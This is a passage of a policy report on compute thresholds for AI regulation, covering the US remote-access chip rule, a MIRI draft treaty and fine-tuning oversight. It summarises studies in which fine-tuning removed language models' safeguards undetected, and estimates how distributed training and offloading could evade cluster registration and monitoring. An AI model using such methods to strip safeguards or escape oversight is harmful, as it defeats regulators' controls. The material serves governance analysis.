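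Data centers have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The law firms' summaries don't make it entirely clear whether all customers from the listed countries count together toward the limit. Wiley describes capacity supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster describes capacity supplied to "companies". If they do count together, a data center that rented one node of eight B200s to each of 42 Chinese customers would need a license. The operator would therefore have to check the ownership of even customers this small to know how close it was to the limit.

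Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption complicates the checks, because a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model. Above the threshold, an operator relying on the exemption has to know both who the customer is and what they use the chips for.

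Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides on applications case by case. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

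The second main part of the rule has no such high threshold. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an increased risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. For other buyers in those five countries, even one advanced server can require a license.

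The rule has already affected large data centers. NVIDIA warned its customers about the legal risk of serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. They also note that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the US and use them from abroad. The new license requirement applies only to exports and to transfers between or within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the US.

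### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them reach the limit. A node of eight B200s has a TPP of 288,000, or 2.4 percent of the limit.

The table compares the capacity needed for the jobs in earlier sections. For jobs limited by memory, the figures exclude activations. The adapter runs show how small the machine can be, but they train far fewer weights than the full runs beside them, so the results should not be treated as equivalent.

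| Job | Without memory-saving methods | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 11 H100s: 1.5% of the limit | 1 H100, offloading: 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 | 288 A100s: 12% | 8 B200s, adapter: 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2 | 156 H100s: 21% | 1 H200, adapter and offloading: 0.13% |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 | 420 H100s: 55% | 8 B200s, adapter and offloading: 2.4% |
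| Pretraining with 10^25 operations in 100 days | 2,900 H100s: 380% | no real change |

All the fine-tuning jobs are below the limit in both columns. A Chinese company could rent enough foreign chips to fine-tune every weight of Kimi K3, the largest open model discussed here, without any memory-saving method. Its provider would not need a license as long as the provider's other Chinese customers left enough of the limit unused.

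Memory alone would push a run over the limit only for a model much larger than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 80 GB each, 758 H100s hold 60,640 GB, enough for the training state of a model with about 5 trillion parameters at 12 bytes per parameter. Open-weight models have grown quickly enough that one could pass that size before long, and offloading or adapters would then determine whether a run needed a license. With H200s, which have more memory for the same TPP, the threshold would rise to nearly 9 trillion parameters.

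The rule's stated purpose is to keep chips from being used at "a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not write it to catch fine-tuning. The rule gives weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of the dangers. It uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in government documents. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. The two still differ widely for small machines, since shipping one B200 to China requires a license, while a Chinese company can rent three hundred of them abroad.

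The limit also allows more pretraining than it may seem to. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same chips, with the same TPP, could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations a year in 8-bit training.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, according to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report. The company used 2,048 of these chips, 2.7 times the present limit, and needed about two months. With 757 chips, just under the limit, the same run would take about five months.

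V3 is an old model, and the best current models probably took far more operations. A company that wants to compete with them also needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and the limit makes all of this harder. But TPP measures speed, and the rule doesn't limit how long a customer may rent, so a patient company can still pretrain a capable model below the threshold. This is possible because of where the bureau set the threshold, and it has almost nothing to do with saving memory.

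### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant in part to limit China's use of data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued that rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), countries in the first tier were exempt from licensing, those in the second could usually expect approval, and those in the third, such as China, could expect refusal. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

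Small purchases had their own exception. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives its limit as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, which the bureau considered too low to be a significant risk to national security. The new limit of 12,000,000 TPP is less than half that, though the two aren't equivalent because the old exception was for buyers in less sensitive countries and covered chips they would own. Still, both administrations treated computing as a serious concern only at hundreds or thousands of chips, far more than fine-tuning requires.

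The AI Diffusion Rule had also created the first US export control on model weights, meant to stop companies from sending the weights of the most powerful American models abroad without permission. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and left out open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. Removing the control therefore makes no difference to an outsider who wants to retrain Kimi K2 or any other open model. It matters more for closed models, because there is no longer an export classification specifically for their weights if a company places them in a foreign data center.

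### From a 2023 proposal to the Remote Access Security Act

Researchers had suggested regulating rented chips well before the government did. In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that large cloud providers verify the identities of customers who rent enough capacity to develop the most advanced models and report suspicious ones, as banks must do with their clients. They saw two advantages over controlling chip sales. A government can allow a customer a certain amount of computing instead of all or nothing, and a provider can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once sold.

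Under the proposed scheme, the government would have set the threshold with industry, adjusted it over time and kept it high enough to spare developers who weren't working at the frontier. Fine-tuning an open model on one node would have been outside the scheme by design.

The 2023 executive order adopted part of this idea, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, collecting names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

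The reporting duty applied only to large training runs, but the identity check had no minimum amount of computing. A foreigner who rented a single GPU for an hour would have had to identify themselves, and the provider would have had a record if investigators later traced a dangerous model to that rental. The proposal would not have required identity checks for Americans.

The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order on cyberattacks, but no final rule seems to have followed.

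Export law has since reintroduced customer checks. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese buyer of H200-class chips must have procedures to check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule then extended ownership checks to foreign data centers.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis. The bill would amend the 2018 export control law to let the Commerce Department regulate the use of controlled chips over a network, even if no one ships or transfers them. That would settle the problem left by the 2009 opinion. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation "on the way".

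| Measure | Whom providers check | Would it cover one rented node? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of American cloud providers | Identity yes, report on training no | Apparently never made final |
| November 2026 rule | Customers of foreign data centers, for ties to China and other listed countries | Only as part of a total above 12,000,000 TPP | In force |
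| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Depends on later rules | Passed by the House, not yet law |

For small runs, the Act matters less than the rules the department would write under it. The department could keep the limit of 12,000,000 TPP or require a check on every foreign rental. A lower limit would cover more fine-tuning, but also far more ordinary business.

### What a provider can learn from a small rental

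A cloud provider knows who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long. It can usually also see how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers could use such information to help oversee large training runs without reading customers' data.

Even at peak speed, a node of eight B200s can do only about 1.6 × 10^21 16-bit operations in a day. That is 1/6,400 of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the provider can be certain that the customer didn't pretrain a frontier model on it that day.

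The same calculation can't rule out fine-tuning. Training an adapter for Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens takes such a node about half an hour. Another customer might use the same half hour to summarize documents, generate images or fine-tune a model to answer questions about tax forms. Even a provider that could tell training from other work would not know whether the training made a model better at chemistry homework or at something dangerous. That depends on the training text, which providers normally promise not to look at.

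Memory-saving methods make this worse by letting customers place a common order instead of an unusual one. Someone who needs 156 H100s to hold Kimi K2's training state probably has to reserve them, and the provider's sales staff may ask what they are for. Many customers rent a single node without speaking to anyone. This may be the methods' largest practical effect on cloud oversight, though no legal threshold accounts for it.

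A provider that tried to identify dangerous small runs from usage records would also face many false alarms. Suppose it rents out single nodes 100,000 times in a month and ten of the rentals serve a dangerous purpose. A test that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms. No test this accurate seems to exist, and even with one, staff would investigate more than 100 harmless rentals for each dangerous one they found.

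A cloud provider can check a customer's identity without recognizing what the customer is training. Identity checks can keep out people already on a sanctions list, discourage some others and help investigators afterward. They are less useful against a customer with a clean record. At $4 per H100 hour, the adapter run on 16 H100s costs about $36, so a provider can afford to verify a payment card but would lose money on the sale if it traced a company's ownership through several countries. The checks also miss customers who buy their own gaming cards or a used server instead of renting from a cloud provider.

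### Fine-tuning as a service

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service see much more of their customers' training than companies that rent out chips. Thinking Machines, whose LoRA tests appear earlier, launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. The customer chooses an open-weight model and runs a short program on an ordinary computer. The program sends batches of text to Tinker, which performs the forward and backward passes on its own chips and updates a LoRA adapter. The customer decides what the model learns from and when to stop, and can download the finished adapter.

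Many customers can share one copy of the frozen model, each with a separate adapter, so nobody has to rent a whole node. This makes small runs cheaper and removes most of the engineering work. It also means the company hosting the model receives the training text in readable form, knows which model the customer is changing, and can test the result.

A fine-tuning service is a better place to look for dangerous fine-tuning than a chip rental. O'Brien and colleagues expected that finding the right data would be the hardest part of restoring dangerous knowledge to a filtered model. A fine-tuning service has to process that data, while a chip provider normally doesn't look at it. The service could refuse a collection of texts about making pathogens, for example, even if the run took only a few minutes.

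Experiments with OpenAI's fine-tuning service show the limits of such checks. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A filter for harmful text might catch those examples, but the team also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though less. The filter would not flag such data, so the service would also have to test the model after training.

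In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the same service to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, which it did 99 percent of the time. The training data and the finished model both passed the kinds of checks a provider would normally use. Passing such checks therefore doesn't prove that a customer has good intentions, although the attack took expertise and services can improve their checks in response.

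Companies also fine-tune models on medical records, contracts and unpublished code. They may accept an automatic filter, but a legal duty for staff to read suspicious data would drive some to rent plain chips instead. Capacity limits are also hard to apply, because if fifty customers share a node, it is unclear how much of its 288,000 TPP each has received.

Refusing a customer is more effective when the model is closed. If a company refuses to fine-tune its own closed model for a customer, the customer has no other legal way to change the weights. With an open-weight model, the customer can download the weights and train on a rented node or their own machine. For these models, checks at services like Tinker would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to do the work themselves. Free software supports adapters and offloading, and each improvement to it reduces the number of people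 the checks would stop.

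## What happens to treaty proposals that would register small clusters?

No law in force sets a compute threshold near the size of an ordinary fine-tuning run. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would set thresholds much closer to that size. It would also make governments register any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and memory-saving methods affect this rule more than any other discussed so far. Training every weight of Kimi K2 ordinarily takes at least 156 H100s, which would have to be registered. A single H200 with enough host memory can train an adapter for the same model and would not have to be registered. Such a machine is limited mainly by its speed, since one chip needs about 290 days to reach the draft's lowest compute threshold.

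### What MIRI proposed

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto.

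| Limit | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | 10^22 operations | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Post-training | 10^23 operations | Ban |
| Any training | 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Registered cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Declared site, inspections, monitoring of use |

Post-training includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so anyone retraining one of today's open-weight models would face the ban at 10^23 operations. The EU's higher fixed threshold for modifiers is 33 times as large, and crossing it brings only duties, not a ban.

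Before a run above 10^22 operations, the developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list.

The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. The definition refers to "mathematical operations done", which probably includes the recomputation in gradient checkpointing. The EU lets developers leave out recomputation, so the same run's total could be up to a third higher under the treaty than under EU rules.

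Governments would have 120 days to locate all clusters above the hardware limit and bring them into declared sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit. Owners would keep their chips, but a small cluster might have to move to a larger data center, where its owner could use it remotely.

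Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't have the political will for such a treaty. The general idea has some support within the industry. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July for an international framework that could slow frontier development.

### Why the limits are so low

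Ideally, a treaty would limit what models can do, but developers learn that only after training a model, when it may be too late to contain it. Governments can instead limit the number of computing operations before training begins, although nobody knows how many it would take to build superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

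The ban starts at 10^24 operations, below the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly to leave room for better algorithms, since they expected the treaty to take effect a year or two later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft treaty, cites estimates that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. After two years at those rates, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken between 9 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^27 at the start.

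The post-training limit is there because many capable models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to those models but can't stop people from using them. They set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 operations because hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident and because models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

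The hardware limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous training, but governments would have far more sites to find. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might eventually have to fall to eight H100s.

One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that a treaty should start from what governments can enforce. A single H100 at full speed could do 10^20 operations in about 27 hours, so if that were enough for superintelligence, a ban at that level would be impractical. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight when choosing its thresholds, and concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

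### Thresholds in other proposals

Three other proposals from 2025 also give numerical thresholds, all of them higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for AI training and mentions 10^25 operations as an example of a ceiling. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both combine bans with licenses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in all four proposals. The table converts their hardware limits from operations per second to H100-equivalents.

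| Proposal | Monitoring or license | Ban on training | Hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Registration above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25, as an example | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |

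The billion-token fine-tune of Kimi K2 takes 2 × 10^20 operations, a fiftieth of the lowest number in the table. *A Narrow Path* also requires a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no fixed threshold in operations. That requirement could in principle cover a small fine-tuning run, but the authorities would have to know about the run.

The hardware limits are closer to what fine-tuning needs. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for the 156 H100s needed for full fine-tuning of Kimi K2, but not for a single node training an adapter. Aguirre's plan would not require a license for either.

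### The memory test of April 2026

MIRI's draft originally measured clusters only by speed. That left a problem with distributed training, in which groups of chips at different sites each train a copy of the model and combine their results over the internet. The draft counted chips working together as one cluster, however far apart they were, but an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

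The memory at each site limits the size of the model that the site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay under the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

The draft treaty now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the amount in 16 H100s), a solution described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites. More sites need more equipment and staff, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose the operation.

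In the full study behind the change, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman of MIRI gives a lower estimate of the cost. The memory test would add about 50 percent to the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 operations, and the evader would again need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. Rahman rates the test as moderately effective and cheap for everyone else. It makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers, distributed training on unregistered hardware could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, including 10^26 operations for less than $4 billion.

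These figures come from Rahman's simulation. The largest published run of this kind of training used 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train a 72.7-billion-parameter model, and most of the evidence on efficiency comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters. The finding that such training can pass 10^24 operations is fairly secure, since the published run used nearly half that many, but the cost of reaching 10^26 is much less certain.

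Offloading could also weaken the memory test. Rahman assumes that accelerator memory limits the model's size at each site, but a site that keeps training state in host memory can train a larger model. The added cost might then be lower than either estimate, although a frontier-scale run would still need very many chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues preferred not to use memory as a trigger. They considered the speed of memory and of the links between chips, but found both too complicated and variable to serve as a clear threshold. MIRI's test instead uses the amount of memory, which datasheets list. MIRI's announcement mentions high-bandwidth memory, but the treaty text uses the broader term "accelerator memory", which seems to include the different type used on gaming cards.

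### Which machines would have to register?

The following calculation is not MIRI's. It applies the draft's two hardware limits to the machines and jobs from earlier sections.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090, 256 GB host memory | 0.15 | 24 GB | No |
| One H200, 1.5 TB host memory | 1 | 141 GB | No |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
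| Eight B200s | 18 | 1,536 GB | Yes, over both limits |
| 156 H100s, for full fine-tuning of Kimi K2 | 156 | 12,480 GB | Yes |
| 288 A100s, for full reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 | 91 | 23,040 GB | Yes |

The H200 machine on which MegaTrain trained every weight of a 120-billion-parameter model has more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, but nearly all of it is host memory, which the draft doesn't count. Including host memory in the test would bring this machine under the treaty, along with a standard server with eight H100s and 2 TB of host memory, a class of machine that Rahman wanted to leave out.

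Without memory-saving methods, the limit of 16 H100s also restricts model size. At 12 bytes per parameter, the chips' 1,280 GB of memory can hold the training state of a model with at most 107 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer because activations also need memory. With an adapter and 4-bit weights, the same chips can retrain a model with a trillion parameters. The memory test can't restore the restriction on model size, because these methods reduce the memory use it measures.

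For reinforcement learning, by contrast, the smaller cluster would have to be registered. Orbit reduced the number of chips for Kimi K2 from 288 to eight, but those eight are B200s, which together are fast enough to exceed the treaty's limit. The previous generation of standard server, with eight H100s, has only half the capacity that would require registration. As chips improve, the treaty would cover more ordinary servers, and inspectors would have more small sites to visit.

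### How far an unregistered machine can go

A banned training run is harder for inspectors to notice on unregistered hardware, though it is still illegal. The time a machine needs to reach each compute threshold therefore matters. The table assumes 16-bit training at 40 percent utilization and ignores delays from moving data.

| Machine | 10^22 operations (monitoring) | 10^23 (post-training ban) | 10^24 (ban on all training) |
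|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Eight B200s (registered) | 16 days | 5 months | 4.4 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take less time, about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization, which is as fast as 16-bit training at full utilization. They call this assumption "realistic but optimistic". At 40 percent utilization, 8-bit training would halve all the times in the table.

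An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in one to three weeks without anyone outside knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this. Their hardware limit is meant to make the ban at 10^24 operations impractical to break, and it probably does, since a run that size would take the cluster two to five years. The limit protects much less against illegal post-training, which would take the same cluster three to six months at 40 percent utilization.

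A single chip is a smaller problem because an H200 would need most of a year to reach the monitoring threshold, and the RTX 3090 would need more than five years.

Still, much fine-tuning fits below 10^22 operations. Within that limit, someone could train an adapter for Kimi K2 on about 77 billion tokens for roughly $28,000, renting H100s at $4 per hour. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which took about 1/770 of the computation set as the monitoring threshold. The treaty would allow a run of that size on any machine without a report.

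The post-training ban would stop some larger projects. At the same price, the million-dollar budget in Wallace and colleagues' worst-case study of GPT-OSS-120B would buy about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, more than three times the limit. The draft would prohibit a well-funded effort like this to make an open model more dangerous, but not the cheap runs that memory-saving methods have made easier.

### Finding small clusters

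Registration depends on governments finding undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how finding them gets harder as sites get smaller.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly good, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much worse, because its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
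| 100 | 0.1 MW | Poor from outside, because it fits in a 12-meter shipping container |

Satellite images can reveal large data centers by their unusual cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Looking for smaller sites also means checking more candidates. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of those.

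MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is about a sixth the size of the smallest site in the table. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. They would rely on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews and whistleblowers as well as images.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they don't think governments can rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 if someone is actively hiding it.

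Sales records can help trace chips already in use, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 sets of 16. Many of these chips are probably slower than an H100, however.

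### Tracking chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the treaty would require the factory to stop making AI chips.

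Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking every chip to hold up better than searching for hidden sites because it doesn't depend on the size of a cluster. Inspectors wouldn't need to recognize a building from the outside. They would need to search only for chips sold before the treaty, and those would gradually become outdated. Barnett also considers new chips much easier to track than old ones. Smuggling would remain a problem, particularly if a few chips were enough for dangerous training. Scher and colleagues point out that China is developing its own chip industry, so the supply may not stay so concentrated.

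Tracking would show who has an H200, but not what they train on it. To check the training, the draft relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements at declared sites, because the on-chip controls that a treaty most needs are also the least developed (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The draft leaves chips below the registration limit outside this system. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude gaming cards from their analysis, although KVCache-AI used two such cards to train an adapter for a 671-billion-parameter model.

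### Better algorithms and the research ban

Even a well-enforced limit would cover less over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if algorithms keep improving by a factor of three each year, the size of the clusters that governments must monitor has to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible once one consumer GPU was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

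According to MIRI's summary, the draft therefore also restricts research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. It is unclear whether this would cover further work on offloading or adapters, which mainly reduce the number of chips needed. The draft also restricts research that undermines verification, and work on moving a job from a registered cluster to an unregistered chip could well count. Such a ban would slow further improvements, but it would not remove software that thousands of people have already downloaded.

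## Do thresholds still do their job, and what could support or replace them?

Regulators can still use a compute threshold to identify which new models are likely to be the most capable, often before training begins. Thresholds have never worked well for tracking what other people do with those models afterward, and memory-saving methods now let more people retrain them. Researchers and governments have considered several alternatives: triggers based on tests, rules for large developers, duties that apply before a company publishes weights, security for unpublished weights, and controls on chips or on the use of models. Duties before publication suit retrained open-weight models best, because nobody can recall the weights later.

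### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute as the first of two filters. A regulator uses it to find models that deserve attention, and tests of those models then help determine which safety measures they need. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly compares a contaminant's concentration with a set level and studies the risk in detail only if the concentration is above that level.

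A first filter should be inexpensive to apply and usable early. Developers plan large runs carefully, so they can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model or the data. Training costs also rise with the number of operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and that 10^26 operations cost ten times as much, so thresholds at those levels don't affect most small developers. A developer who cuts operations just to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model.

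Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More operations usually reduce a model's prediction error, a lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore wouldn't use the operation count alone to decide which safety measures a company must take. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also distinguishes between light and heavy rules. If a threshold only requires registration, setting it badly creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies. A rule that stops a company from deploying a model needs a much more careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

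Unlike the EU, Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and outside developers do it so often that measuring every version would be impractical. Because fine-tuning can still improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, they suggest setting the threshold with these gains in mind, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin, and having testers fine-tune the original model to find out what it can do.

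Their filter leaves out small fine-tuning runs on purpose. That is reasonable if someone has tested the original model thoroughly. It works less well when the original is a capable open-weight model that never reached the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

### How well does compute track risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere presented the argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but much of the evidence for the argument is public.

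The best score on a public leaderboard by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about size, because training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a larger one on little.

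Hooker's other examples bear more directly on thresholds. One biological model took six times the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, without clearly posing a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, because the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would then apply. And two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of any compute threshold, even if only one learns to refuse dangerous requests, a difference that fine-tuning can create with a handful of examples.

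In 2025, Epoch AI and policy specialists from Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models that probably share the same pretraining. GPT-4o answered 48 percent of difficult science questions correctly, and o1, which had additional reasoning training, answered 77 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer, which uses more compute after training. Even so, the example shows that two models with similar total training compute can differ greatly in ability.

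*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a training threshold may match one above it if the user spends enough compute on each answer, although a model of GPT-4's generation might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. If the threshold also counted this compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know in advance.

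Dean Ball makes an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. US law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to reduce the cost of compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. Ball sees two bad choices for a regulator. It can raise the threshold as the frontier advances, which leaves out smaller developers who soon reach the same ability, or keep it fixed, which brings in more and more of the industry as chips get cheaper.

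Heim and Koessler describe nearly the same dilemma, and rough arithmetic shows how quickly it develops. Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and the price of an operation halves every two years. After two years, matching a model that took 10^25 operations would take 1.1 × 10^24, and the cost would have fallen from $7 million to about $400,000. To keep covering that ability, a regulator would have to regulate developers with very small budgets.

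Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would drop older models as newer ones came out, even though anyone could still download and retrain the older ones.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball calls thresholds reasonable for the temporary purpose of getting the largest developers to talk to the government. Epoch AI and its coauthors also think compute can help choose which models to examine, though they expect it to become a worse guide. Hooker gives strong evidence against using compute to measure risk, which Heim and Koessler don't propose, but weaker evidence against using it to decide which models to examine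 first.

### Does the frontier stay visible?

The case for looking first at the largest training runs depends on new dangers appearing there. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they probably will, because the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. But efficiency keeps improving, so a small developer may eventually match those models' capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why new dangers could still appear first in the largest runs.

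They write a model's performance as

performance = A(H(investment))

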